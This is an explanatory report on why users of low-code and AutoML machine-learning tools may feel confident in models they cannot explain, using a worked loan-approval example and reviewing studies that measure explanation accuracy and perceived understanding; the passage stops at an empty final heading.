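# Why users of low-code machine learning feel confident in models they cannot explain

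## Low-code machine learning and what it means to explain a prediction

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from past examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule by hand. The resulting rule, called a model, takes in facts about a new case and returns an output. A classification model returns one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". Low-code machine learning means building a model through menus, diagrams or automated steps, with little or no programming. If it needs none, it is also called "no-code". In *Designing for Ethical AI*, a doctoral thesis on hiring software, Narayanan (2025) lists screening CVs, predicting who will resign and deciding promotions among the tasks that human-resources managers can now do with such tools.

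The tools differ in how much they leave to the user. KNIME, Orange and RapidMiner are visual workflow editors, in which the user connects boxes that each represent an operation on the data. Automated machine learning (AutoML) tools choose, train and tune the model themselves; Google and Amazon both offer one in their cloud services. A newer route is to ask a chatbot for the code. In *Understanding the Effects of GenAI as No-Code Alternative for Teaching Machine Learning* (Strobel, 2026), students at a Singapore polytechnic chose between KNIME and a chatbot for a semester project to build a credit-risk classifier. Those who used the chatbot still had to run and debug its code, and no student without coding experience chose it, so this route is not yet fully no-code.

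### A session, step by step

A hypothetical credit officer at a small lender has no training in machine learning but has a spreadsheet of 2,000 past loans. Each row holds eight facts from the application: monthly income, monthly debt payments, loan amount, loan term, savings, years in the current job, missed payments in the past two years, and whether the applicant owns a home. In a ninth column she has put "approve" for the 1,600 loans that were repaid and "refuse" for the 400 that were not. She wants a model that fills in the ninth column for new applicants.

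She starts by loading the table. The tool infers whether each column holds numbers, categories or dates, and applies a method for handling blank cells. It may also drop columns. Qlik's *Performing detailed model analysis* shows that the company's no-code product drops columns that are too closely correlated with others, contribute little, or reveal the outcome to be predicted. *AutoML in Cybersecurity* (2025) lists several AutoML libraries for programmers that clean out missing values and one, AutoGluon, that discards duplicate and constant columns. If income and savings are closely correlated in the officer's table, the tool may drop savings before training, and anyone who later gives low savings as the reason for a prediction will be naming a column that the model never had. The lender's table also covers only people who got a loan, so the model learns nothing from the applicants whom the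 lender turned away.

Next she picks the column to predict. The column has two values, so the tool infers that the task is classification. Training also requires a metric to optimize. Amazon's SageMaker Canvas selects this metric if the user does not, according to *Use advanced metrics in your analyses* from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Optimizing for plain accuracy treats refusing a good loan and approving a bad one as equally serious mistakes, although few lenders would see them that way.

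Then she presses the button that starts training. According to Google Cloud's *Data splits for tabular data*, Google's tool by default assigns 80% of the rows at random to a training set, 10% to a validation set and 10% to a test set, which for the officer means 1,600, 200 and 200 rows. It trains many candidate models on the training rows, compares them on the validation rows, and uses the best settings to build an ensemble, which combines several models. Google advises against the default split where the data are time-sensitive or one class is much rarer than the other, because the random draw does not preserve the proportions of the classes. Loan data arguably have both problems, because the economy of five years ago is a poor guide to this year's borrowers and defaults are the minority. The officer would have to know this to change the setting.

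After training, she reads an accuracy figure, say 87%, or 174 of the 200 test rows. Four in five of her past loans were repaid, so a model that approved everybody would score about 80%, which makes 87% less impressive than it sounds. With only 200 test rows, a different random draw could easily move the figure four or five points up or down. In Google's tool, the figure also comes from an evaluation model, and the software then retrains a separate model on all 2,000 rows to handle real applicants. Retraining is sensible, since more data usually helps, but she can't tell from the accuracy figure that it happened.

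Last, she applies the model by typing in the eight facts about a new applicant, and gets back "refuse" with a score of 65%. The tool returns "refuse" whenever the score is above 50%, a cut-off she did not set either.

Visual editors make more of the workflow visible by giving each operation its own box. *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (Detjen, Finster and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user can see the order of the steps in a diagram and still choose an unsuitable validation method, and that a beginner can build a plausible workflow without understanding the statistical reasons behind it.

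### What current platforms show

In SageMaker Canvas the officer would see her accuracy score next to a chart of "column impact", which AWS's *Evaluate your model's performance* defines as the percentage weight a column has in predictions relative to the other columns. This percentage describes the model as a whole, so if missed payments have an impact of 40%, she still does not know how much they counted for the applicant in front of her. Before any model exists, she can click a button that, according to AWS's *Preview your model*, returns an estimated accuracy and a preliminary idea of each column's influence.

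Google's console is similar. In a Google Skills training exercise, the evaluation page shows the importance of each column. Feature attributions, which divide the credit for a single prediction among the inputs, appear only if the user turns on an option when deploying the model. An officer who leaves the option off gets only a class and a score.

Independent reviews support this. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AutoML, H2O Driverless AI, Orange, KNIME and RapidMiner often provide no more explanation than a general ranking of inputs or a static plot. Narayanan audited the interfaces of Dataiku, DataRobot, H2O and RapidMiner from a non-expert's perspective. He studied fairness, so his results apply only partly to explanation, but he found that most tools display final metrics without showing what caused a bias, and that many interfaces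 encourage people to trust the output too much. *Interpretable by Design* (2025) found that only five of 15 AutoML tools met basic standards of transparency, such as documenting the algorithms' settings.

The two largest vendors named here have recently cut back their explanation services. Google Cloud deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on March 16, 2026, and will shut it down a year later. (Vertex AI is now called the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to AI Magazine's *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026).) AWS closed SageMaker Clarify to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing customers keep it, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. Google suggests the open-source libraries SHAP and LIME as alternatives, and AWS suggests SHAP among other tools. Both libraries require programming, so they are a poor fit for people who chose a low-code tool to avoid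 it. AWS still documents the simpler column impact chart in Canvas, and Google's list of withdrawals does not include the column chart on its evaluation page.

### One refusal, four kinds of model

A correct explanation of the refusal depends on the kind of model the tool built, which in an AutoML session the officer also did not choose. Suppose the applicant earns €2,400 a month, pays €900 a month on existing debts, and wants to borrow €12,000 over four years. He has €500 in savings, has been in his job for one year, missed two payments in the past two years, and rents his home.

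A **decision tree** is a branching series of tests. This applicant goes through two of them, which show that he missed more than one payment and that his monthly debt payments are above €800. The branch ends there, and the output is "refuse" because 30 of the 41 past borrowers who reached the same point failed to repay. A correct explanation gives those two tests and his answers to them. It also states that the other six inputs played no part, so changing any of them would not have changed the output.

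**Logistic regression** is a scoring formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The example below uses invented weights, and a plus sign means the input pushes the prediction toward "refuse".

| Input | Applicant | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | | | −1.5 |
| Monthly income | €2,400 | −0.5 per €1,000 | −1.2 |
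| Monthly debt payments | €900 | +1.0 per €1,000 | +0.9 |
| Loan amount | €12,000 | +0.05 per €1,000 | +0.6 |
| Loan term | 4 years | +0.1 per year | +0.4 |
| Savings | €500 | −0.2 per €1,000 | −0.1 |
| Years in current job | 1 | −0.1 per year | −0.1 |
| Missed payments | 2 | +0.8 each | +1.6 |
| Owns a home | no | −0.4 if yes | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **+0.6** |

The conversion is 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), which for a total of 0.6 gives a probability of about 65%, so the output is "refuse". A correct explanation would include that the missed payments contributed most toward refusal, that income contributed most toward approval, and that the result was close. With one missed payment instead of two, the total falls to −0.2, the probability falls to 45%, and the output becomes "approve". The explanation should also state what the applicant is being compared with. His single year in the job contributes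 only −0.1 in the table, but ten years would have contributed −1.0, enough on its own to reverse the decision. "His short time in the job" is therefore a fair explanation if he is compared with a settled employee, but wrong if he is compared with someone who has spent no time in the job.

A **random forest** is a large collection of decision trees. The software grows each tree on a different random sample of the rows, with a random subset of inputs available at each branching, and the forest returns the class that most of its trees predict. If 189 of 300 trees predict "refuse" for an applicant, a complete explanation would include the path taken through each of the 300 trees and the count of their predictions. No single path is the reason, because any two of those 189 trees may have reached "refuse" by different tests. In a sentence or two, a person can correctly state only which changes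 to the applicant's figures would reverse the majority and which would not.

A **neural network** passes the inputs through layers of calculating units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple curve or cut-off to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. A very small network for the loan table, with two layers of 16 units and one output, has 433 adjustable numbers. Listing the arithmetic would explain the refusal accurately but help nobody. A useful explanation again consists of statements about what changes the output, but here each statement has to be about this particular applicant. A second missed payment adds 0.8 to anyone's total in the scoring formula, whereas its effect in the network can depend on the other seven inputs. It might cause this applicant to be refused but barely change the output for someone with twice the income.

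All four models refuse the same man, and the officer would owe a different explanation for each.

### The model's record, the model's reasons and the world's

She may know from the test figure that the model is usually right, subject to the reservations above. She doesn't need to understand how the model works to know this.

Knowing why a model refused a loan applicant is different from understanding credit risk, and experience with borrowers can get in the way. Someone with twenty years in lending might say the model refused an applicant because he had been in his job for only one year. That may be a sound judgement about credit risk, but it is a false account of the decision tree, which never tested his years in the job and would have refused him even if he had been there for thirty. Explanation accuracy, the match between a person's account of a prediction and what the model did, concerns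 only knowledge of how the model reached its prediction.

A correct account of the model does not explain why people fail to repay. Missed payments may predict default because illness or a lost job causes both. Deleting the two missed payments from the applicant's record would change the formula's output without affecting his ability to repay. Finding a cheaper flat would improve his ability to repay, but the output would stay the same because rent is not among the eight inputs.

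### The explanation gap

Perceived understanding is how well a person says they understand the model. Confidence in the prediction is how sure they are that the output is correct. The officer can have a lot of one and little of the other. She may trust the refusal because of the 87% while admitting that she has no idea what produced it, or she may follow the decision tree easily and think its answer is wrong. Abarca and colleagues tested explanation displays on a no-code platform, using one questionnaire for satisfaction with the explanations, including whether people felt they comprehended them, and another for trust in automation, including confidence. These scales only approximate the two concepts here, but they do separate the feeling of following an explanation from the willingness to rely on the system.

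The explanation gap is the amount by which a user's perceived understanding exceeds what her explanation accuracy supports. An officer has this gap if she says she understands the tree well but wrongly cites years in the job as the reason for a decision. An officer who says "I couldn't tell you why, but it is usually right" does not have the gap, even if she would explain the decision poorly, because she doesn't claim to understand it. The gap can exist even when the model is right, since an officer can be mistaken about the reasons for a correct refusal.

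Abarca and colleagues use a similar term, "explainability gap", for a different problem, which is that no-code platforms make models easy to build but leave out the tools for understanding them. A vendor can supply those tools. The explanation gap is the difference between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. New charts could leave that gap unchanged, or widen it if they raise people's sense of understanding more than their actual understanding.

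## How explanation accuracy and perceived understanding are measured

To find an explanation gap, a researcher must test how well a person can explain the model's predictions and ask the same person to estimate how well they understand the model. Both are hard to measure well, and the two measurements are often in units that can't be compared.

### Scoring answers against the model

Suppose the credit officer's model rejects an applicant who would have repaid. If she predicts on a test that the model will output "approve", her answer is wrong even though she judged the applicant correctly, because the question was about the model's output.

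This rule can fail if the test cases are chosen carelessly. The officer's model matches the true outcome for about 87% of applicants, so someone who knew borrowers perfectly but had never seen the model could score 87% by always giving the true outcome. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, prevented this by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs for each class. Always giving the true outcome then scores 50%, the same as guessing at random. However, the model is wrong far more often in such a test than in ordinary use. Participants have to know this, and Hase and Bansal ran a screening test to check that they did.

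### Tests of explanation accuracy

In forward simulation, a person sees a new case and predicts the model's output. Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates, who studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. They could not look back at the examples while predicting, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned, so the scores partly reflect memory.

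A person can also pass this test for the wrong reason. If borrowers who miss payments tend to be new in their jobs, an officer who wrongly thinks the decision tree tests years in the job will still predict most of its refusals correctly.

Asking what change would flip the output exposes her mistake. She will say that ten more years in the job would have turned the refusal into an approval, but the tree does not use that column. With the scoring formula, one missed payment instead of two would flip the output, but owning a home would not, because it would lower the total only from 0.6 to 0.2. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation. They usually show people the altered case and ask for the new output, which is easier to score than changes that people invent themselves. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026)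 both apply the method to language models, and the second also records how difficult people found the predictions.

People can often use common sense to predict how a change to a case will affect a model's output. For example, anyone would guess that an extra missed payment hurts a loan application. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), annotators therefore had to follow the model's explanation wherever it was relevant and use their own knowledge only to fill its gaps. Software that generates altered cases can also produce ones that would never occur. One of Hase and Bansal's altered reviews described a film as "simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The test covers only the changes the researcher thought to ask about.

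Hase and Bansal used both kinds of simulation with a neural network that predicted, from a table of personal records, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanations, the students answered about 71% of the questions correctly. Explanations from LIME raised this by 11 percentage points. The other four methods made no clear difference, although the study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

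A quicker test is to ask users which inputs mattered. When the decision tree refused the applicant, it used only missed payments and monthly debt payments, so the answer key is exact. A forest or a neural network offers no such short list, so the researcher has to take the key from a feature attribution method, which may be wrong. In one of Hase and Bansal's examples, changing three words of a film review flipped the model's output from positive to negative, yet LIME had given each of those words a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. A key based on those weights would treat the words as unimportant. Even a correct list of inputs leaves out which direction each one moved the output and at what value the output would have changed.

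Free-text explanations can include all of this, but they are slow to score. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, suggest breaking an explanation into concepts, relations and propositions and counting how many match an expert's. In their example, the expert's account of a car's cruise control contains ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. A rubric for loan refusals would also have to deduct marks for false statements, or an officer could get full marks for the tree by listing all eight inputs. People who write poorly may understand more than their scores show. Hoffman and colleagues also point out that explaining improves understanding, so taking the test changes the understanding being measured.

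Some rubrics cover more than explanation accuracy. *Applying Interdisciplinary Frameworks to Understand Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) describes a study of 30 people and a public employment algorithm. The researchers coded each answer for six "facets of understanding": explaining, interpreting, applying, empathizing, taking another's perspective and reflecting on oneself. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) used the same rubric and found that no participant showed all six, though several combined as many as four in one answer. A counselor's empathy with a job-seeker, though important to the work, does not show that the counselor knows how the algorithm reached its score.

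In the last test, users try to spot the model's errors. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes such tasks as promising, along with prediction tasks followed by an interview. Scoring this test does require the true outcome, because an error is a mismatch between the model's output and the truth. This makes the test especially easy to pass on expertise alone. An experienced lender may recognize a bad loan refusal without knowing how the model reached it, so she should also have to explain why the model went wrong.

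Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of test, because different kinds can give conflicting results. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it.

### Asking people how well they understand

The simplest way to measure perceived understanding is to ask people how much they agree with a statement. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, had people rate "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" from 1 to 5 after every question.

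Hoffman and colleagues developed a longer questionnaire, the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. They define satisfaction as how much users feel they understand the system. The items ask whether an explanation is understandable, detailed enough and complete, but also whether it is useful for the person's goals and helps them judge when to trust the tool. An officer could therefore get a high total because she finds the explanation useful, so her answer to the item on understanding is worth reporting separately.

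The evidence for the scale is fairly thin. Hoffman and colleagues had 35 practitioners judge the items and found that answers to different items agreed well with one another. But only eight volunteers tested whether the scale could distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They gave the good ones 42.75 on average and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The bad explanations were sparse and cluttered with irrelevant details. Well-written but false explanations would be a harder test, and one more relevant to low-code users.

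Trust in Automation scales measure how reliable a system seems and whether the person would depend on it, which is closer to confidence in the prediction. A higher score is not always better. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should raise trust only where it is justified, so a good explanation of a bad model should lower trust.

People's answers to separate questionnaires on satisfaction and trust, like those in the study by Abarca and colleagues, may reflect one general impression. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), average ratings of satisfaction, trust, understandability and completeness mostly rose and fell together across 30 scenarios.

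*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) reports more separation between making sense of a system's results and being able to see how it produced them. Researchers assigned each participant two of four prototype automated model-building systems. Forty-three people tested at least one and completed a long survey about it, and the analysis used only each person's first test. In a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike, the questions about these two kinds of understanding fell into different groups. On a scale where positive numbers mean agreement, the average response was 0.66 to "I have confidence in the system's results" but −0.41 to "The system explained to me how I got a particular prediction". On average, then, these users had some confidence in the results without claiming that the system had explained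 them. This difference is not an explanation gap, and the study could not have detected one because it did not test explanation accuracy.

In the same study, 38 users also completed a questionnaire on skills and personality. Those who did better on tests of numeracy and of resisting intuitive but wrong answers reported making more sense of the results. No trait significantly predicted how well users thought they could see where the results came from. The sample was small, and 20 of the 38 already used machine learning or AI tools, so the findings may not hold for beginners. Self-rated expertise in data science correlated more strongly with self-rated numeracy than with tested numeracy, which suggests that asking people how expert they are is a poor substitute for testing them.

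### A stated chance of being right

Researchers can also ask participants in a forward simulation how likely each of their answers is to be right. With two classes, the scale should run from 50% to 100%, since anyone who thinks an answer is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one. Hoffman and colleagues recommend collecting a confidence rating and a short justification with every prediction a participant makes. The rating measures confidence in the participant's own answer, which differs from confidence in the model's prediction. The officer may be 95% sure that the model will refuse an applicant and also think that refusing him would be a mistake.

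In an invented example, a group of loan officers takes two tests of 20 cases, one on a decision tree and one on a random forest. Each test has five cases each of correct approvals, incorrect approvals, correct refusals and incorrect refusals. The figures are averages for the group.

| | Decision tree | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs predicted correctly | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Share right | 0.85 | 0.60 |
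| Mean confidence | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Overconfidence (mean confidence − share right) | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Share right, corrected for guessing | 0.7 | 0.2 |

When the officers move from the tree to the forest, their accuracy falls by 25 points but their confidence falls by only four, so their overconfidence rises from 0.03 to 0.24.

The last row corrects for lucky guesses with the formula (share right − 0.5) / 0.5, which gives 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The officers would score 0.7 for the tree if they knew the output in 14 cases and guessed the other six, getting three of those right. They would score 0.2 for the forest if they knew four cases and guessed 16, getting half of those right. In raw scores, the officers seem to understand the forest about 70% as well as the tree (12 against 17), but after the correction it is less than a third as well. The corrected score should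 not go into the overconfidence formula, because the officers' stated chances of being right already include their chances of guessing correctly.

A single officer's score of 12 means little, because about a quarter of people who guessed every answer would score 12 or more. Because half of the model's outputs in this test are wrong, the cases may also be harder to predict than ordinary applications. An officer whose confidence suits ordinary applications could look overconfident here, so the difference between the two models is more informative than either figure alone.

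### What a rating can be compared with

Now suppose that the officers rate their understanding of the forest at 5 out of 7 instead of stating probabilities. We cannot subtract the 60% they got right from this rating, because an officer who ticks 5 is not claiming to be right a particular percentage of the time. Any conversion to a percentage would be arbitrary. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71% and a gap of 11 points, but the scale starts at 1, so 5 is also two-thirds of the way from the bottom to the top, which gives 67% and a gap of 7 points. Hase and Bansal also note that ratings have no absolute scale between users, so one officer's 5 may mean the same as another's 3.

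Some comparisons remain valid. If the same officers rate their understanding of both the tree and the forest at 5, but their explanation accuracy falls from 85% for the tree to 60% for the forest, their perceived understanding has not fallen with their accuracy. This comparison doesn't show how big the gap is, or whether the rating of the tree was already too high. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) describes a similar comparison by Lage and colleagues, who recorded accuracy, response time and satisfaction as explanations became more complex, and found that satisfaction fell.

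Researchers can also check whether higher ratings are associated with more correct answers. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For the table of personal records, they estimated that the chance of a correct answer changed by between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points when the rating was 5 instead of 4. This range does not rule out a link, but a one-point difference in rating was of very little use for judging how well a student could predict the model.

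Researchers can also compare people's ratings of their own understanding before and after a test, or before and after they try to explain the model. An officer who lowers her rating from 5 to 3 after getting eight of 20 cases wrong is revising her own first estimate.

Comparing a person's two ratings of her own understanding assumes that "high understanding" means the same thing to her both times. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI about one of two systems: an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' employment chances, or a wristband that detects falls. The participants read a short description of the system and rated their understanding, asked questions for up to half an hour, voted on whether to adopt the system, and then rated their understanding again. At the first rating, only four said that they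 did not understand the system well. Those who claimed high understanding gave very different reasons. A personnel counselor described which decision the algorithm would support, whereas a pensioner mentioned watching television programs about AI on sleepless nights.

After the questions, self-rated understanding rose for four people and fell for six, while nine became more confident in their vote. One of the six whose rating fell said the conversation had made clear that they did not understand the system. Schmude and colleagues point to earlier research in which people felt they understood less after learning more. A lower second rating may therefore mean that the first was too high, or that the person now has a higher standard for "high understanding". Only a test of explanation accuracy could help show which. Schmude and colleagues did not give one, and their participants had not built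 the systems they were judging.

### Prediction tests and real decisions

Good results on a prediction test may not carry over to decisions. Buçinca and colleagues showed people 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether the fat content was above a given percentage. It explained its judgments with either four pictures of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognized. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the judgment about fat themselves, most of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

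| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Deciding for oneself: trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Deciding for oneself: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answers trusted the list of ingredients less than the other version. People making decisions trusted it more, even though it left them 15 points worse at catching the AI's mistakes, and their self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the two versions.

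Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the reversal, because people have to study the explanations to predict the AI but can skip them when making a decision. When 11 other people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, most preferred the similar meals, as the people predicting the AI had done. A forward simulation therefore probably shows what users can work out when they have to concentrate on the model, and a busy credit officer may do worse. The participants were online workers judging food with a ready-made system, so the size of the effect among people who build their own models is unknown.

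### How often researchers test people at all

Few papers on explainable AI report studies with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. Only 253 had a title or abstract with terms that suggested an evaluation by people, such as "user interview". They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a human study.

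The true share is probably higher. The search covered phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of work, and nobody checked the other 18,001 papers by hand. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, which examined 300 papers from leading conferences and found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had undercounted tenfold, the share would be only 7%.

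Of the 128 studies, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether they thought the method was explainable, which measures perceived understanding but does not test explanation accuracy.

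## What studies of low-code users have found

No published study seems to have tested whether low-code users explain complex models less accurately than simple ones while feeling that they understand both equally well. In such a study, people without training could build a decision tree and a random forest from the same table, predict each model's output for new cases, and rate how well they understood each model. Existing studies each cover part of this, mostly with small groups, and some include few real beginners.

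One reason may be that researchers study parts of the subject separately. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) notes that studies with non-experts typically measure one of three things: how well people do a task with explanations, whether they know when to trust the model, or how much they say they understand and trust it. A study that measures only one of these cannot reveal an explanation gap.

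### Building a working model

Researchers have easily shown that beginners can build models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025), 15 people with varied technical backgrounds used an AutoML system based on a language model for tasks such as classifying images and texts. Both newcomers and experienced practitioners could complete the tasks.

Thys, Vanacken and Rovelo Ruiz (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Automation*, had similar success and also asked people what they understood. Their tool, NovaClass, trains a large neural network to classify text. The user uploads a table, picks the text columns and the class column, and presses a button. A chatbot beside the settings explains them and, later, the results. All 24 participants built a working fake-news classifier. The tool is meant for novices, but only eight of the 24 had never trained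 a model.

Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5. The novices' median rating was 4 for both "I understand the tool" and understanding its overall process, but only 2.5 for "I understand the model evaluation metrics", compared with 5 among experienced users. These metrics include accuracy and the F1 score, which falls if a classifier raises many false alarms or misses many of the cases it should catch. The novices therefore recognized and reported a gap in their knowledge, which is some evidence against the idea that low-code users feel they understand everything. Nobody asked them to explain any of the classifier's predictions.

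Even so, 17 of the 24 said they would deploy their models in the real world. The most common reason, given by ten people, was a high accuracy or F1 score. Anyone who relies on a model because of its test results has to be able to judge the test, but the novices rated themselves lowest on the metrics. One of the seven who refused to deploy wrote, "I do not know what the model bases itself on to make a decision". These seven may have understood their models no worse than the others did, but they treated their ignorance as a reason not to deploy.

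In another task, participants had to work out why a classifier performed badly. The cause was that some classes had far more rows than others, much as repaid loans outnumber defaults in the credit officer's table. Seventeen people found the cause, and 18 felt at least somewhat certain that they had. Thys and colleagues did not report which people felt this way, but at least one of the seven who got it wrong must have, and all seven may have. The chatbot was the most popular aid in this task, with 15 users, so the number of correct answers partly reflects the chatbot's knowledge. Several participants caught it making mistakes during the study.

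NovaClass also comes closest to addressing complexity, because everyone used it to build a second, more complicated kind of classifier called a cascade, which replaces a single choice among several classes with a series of yes-or-no classifiers. In a hypothetical cascade for a shop's product descriptions, the first classifier might separate books from everything else, and the second might separate clothing from what is left. To explain why the cascade labeled an item "clothing", a user would have to explain both why the first classifier did not label it a book and why the second labeled it clothing.

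Thys and colleagues asked participants an easier question, which classifier in the series performed worst. Twenty-two people answered correctly, mostly with the help of a performance report or the chatbot. Many users, including experienced ones, had switched the cascade on as instructed without paying attention to the tool's explanation of what it would do. Participants rated their understanding of the whole tool, so the ratings cannot show whether the cascade felt harder to understand than the single classifier.

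### Explanations inside the tool

Abarca and colleagues came closer to testing explanations. Ten novices and ten experts used DashAI, an open-source no-code platform, to train models on a table of customers and then opened three displays. One ranks the inputs by how much the model's performance drops when the software shuffles each input's values. Another plots how the predicted probability changes as a single input changes. The third, KernelSHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction for one customer.

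Success rates on these tasks ranged from 80% to 100%. To succeed, participants had to generate the display and interpret it aloud, but Abarca and colleagues do not state what made an interpretation correct. They mention errors in both generating and analyzing the displays, so they presumably rejected some interpretations. Everyone had also just watched a video that showed how to interpret each display. The success rates therefore measure whether people could use the interface and say something about what it showed, but not whether their explanations were accurate.

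The rates are also based on fewer people than they appear to be. Half of the participants generated the displays one at a time, and the other half generated all three and compared them. The 80% for KernelSHAP, the only display that explains a single prediction, therefore represents eight people out of ten, although the results table lists 20 participants. With so few people, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. Abarca and colleagues do not give separate rates for novices and experts.

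DashAI's users trained nearest-neighbor models, which give a new customer the class that is most common among the past customers who resemble her most. A full explanation of a prediction would include who those past customers were and how they resemble her. None of the three displays lists them, so a participant could read every display correctly and still not know which past customers the prediction was based on.

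Participants nevertheless tended to agree with the statement "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works", with a median of 4 out of 5. They agreed even more strongly, with a median of 5, that the explanations showed how accurate the model was. The second result is odd because none of the displays is designed to report accuracy, and the ranking of inputs shows only how far performance falls. Participants may have been thinking of figures they had seen elsewhere in DashAI, or they may have taken a clear explanation as a sign of an accurate model, which would be a serious mistake. The questionnaire cannot distinguish between these possibilities. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), which studied people who had not built the model, gives some reason to worry. It found that the explanations people considered easy to understand were both better understood and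 more misleading.

Abarca and colleagues conclude that the explanations made the system seem more predictable and raised people's confidence in it. Their design can't show this because all 20 participants saw explanations and rated the system only afterward, so there are no ratings without explanations to compare with.

Kuppusami, Wang and Nacenta (2026), in *CUVE*, tried to make the model's inputs easier to interpret. Their no-code tool turns each row of a table into a small picture, using a design made by the user, and trains an image classifier on the pictures. For example, a card payment might become a large red circle if it was made far from the cardholder's home, or a small green one if it was made nearby. Because the user can see the same pictures that the classifier receives, they can group the pictures by predicted class and look for what each group has in common.

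Sixteen people, eight of them non-experts, built one classifier with CUVE and another with Python code. Three non-experts and three experts said that CUVE made it easy to understand why the model made a particular prediction. Kuppusami and colleagues did not check whether these six were right. The six could have mistaken one feature for another. In the card example, color and size always change together, so someone could be sure that the classifier uses color when it really uses size, and she could not discover the mistake from the grouped pictures. One participant described starting to see a pattern after 20 seconds, so a feeling of understanding can evidently come that quickly, whether or not the classifier uses the same pattern.

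### Whether beginners are more confident than experts

Studies of DashAI and NovaClass differ on whether novices or experienced users are more trusting. With DashAI, novices tended to trust the system more readily, as might be expected of people who know less about what can go wrong, while experts were more critical of how detailed and complete the explanations were. With NovaClass, experienced users reported more trust and understanding, with a median of 4.05 out of 5 against 3.64 for novices.

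Neither result is strong. The difference in satisfaction between DashAI's novices and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Abarca and colleagues report no test of the difference in trust, and they call the reliability of their trust scale, 0.60, "questionable". The NovaClass difference was significant, but the score averages answers about trust with answers about understanding, so experienced users may have scored higher simply because they understood more.

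Both results could also be true. DashAI's users judged explanation displays, and experts probably expect more detail from them than beginners do. NovaClass's users judged a tool and its performance figures, which beginners found hard to interpret. A beginner could be easily satisfied with an explanation and still find an F1 score confusing. Neither study can show which group was overconfident, because neither compared the ratings with what each group understood.

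Experienced users can also be wary. *AutoML in The Wild* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2023) interviewed 19 people who used AutoML at work and found them well aware of its shortcomings. Two described it as a "double black-box", because an opaque process chooses a model that is itself opaque. A software engineer in finance said her company ran credit scores through its existing model first, then through AutoML, and became suspicious if the results differed greatly. A machine-learning engineer looked at how performance changed during training and trusted the results if the curves made sense.

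All 19 people had at least two years of experience with machine learning, and most were engineers or researchers. The credit officer could not easily copy their checks, because she has no earlier model to compare with and would not know what a sensible training curve looks like. The checks also don't explain individual predictions. A new model that repeated all the old one's mistakes would pass the finance engineer's comparison.

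Some of the people Sun and colleagues interviewed also had to explain AutoML's results to clients. The finance engineer made her own charts because she found the automatic ones "ugly, not informative, and not easy to understand". A researcher at a human-resources company said that too many technical details only confuse clients more, so he tried to tell them just enough. At both companies, someone with technical knowledge decided what to leave out. At a small lender with a low-code tool, the person who has to simplify the results for others may also need a simplified explanation.

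Earlier AutoML research often focused on trust. Sun and colleagues describe one study in which data scientists distrusted automatically generated models, largely because they could not see how the system had made them. In another study they describe, performance figures and charts increased users' trust. Jenytin's master's thesis on explanations in AutoML, *Should a machine be trusted?* (2021), argues that users need to match their trust to the system's actual reliability. *The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* describes a study in which end users could instead rank automatically built models by how useful they found them. Users can find a model useful without knowing how it works.

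### Noticing mistakes

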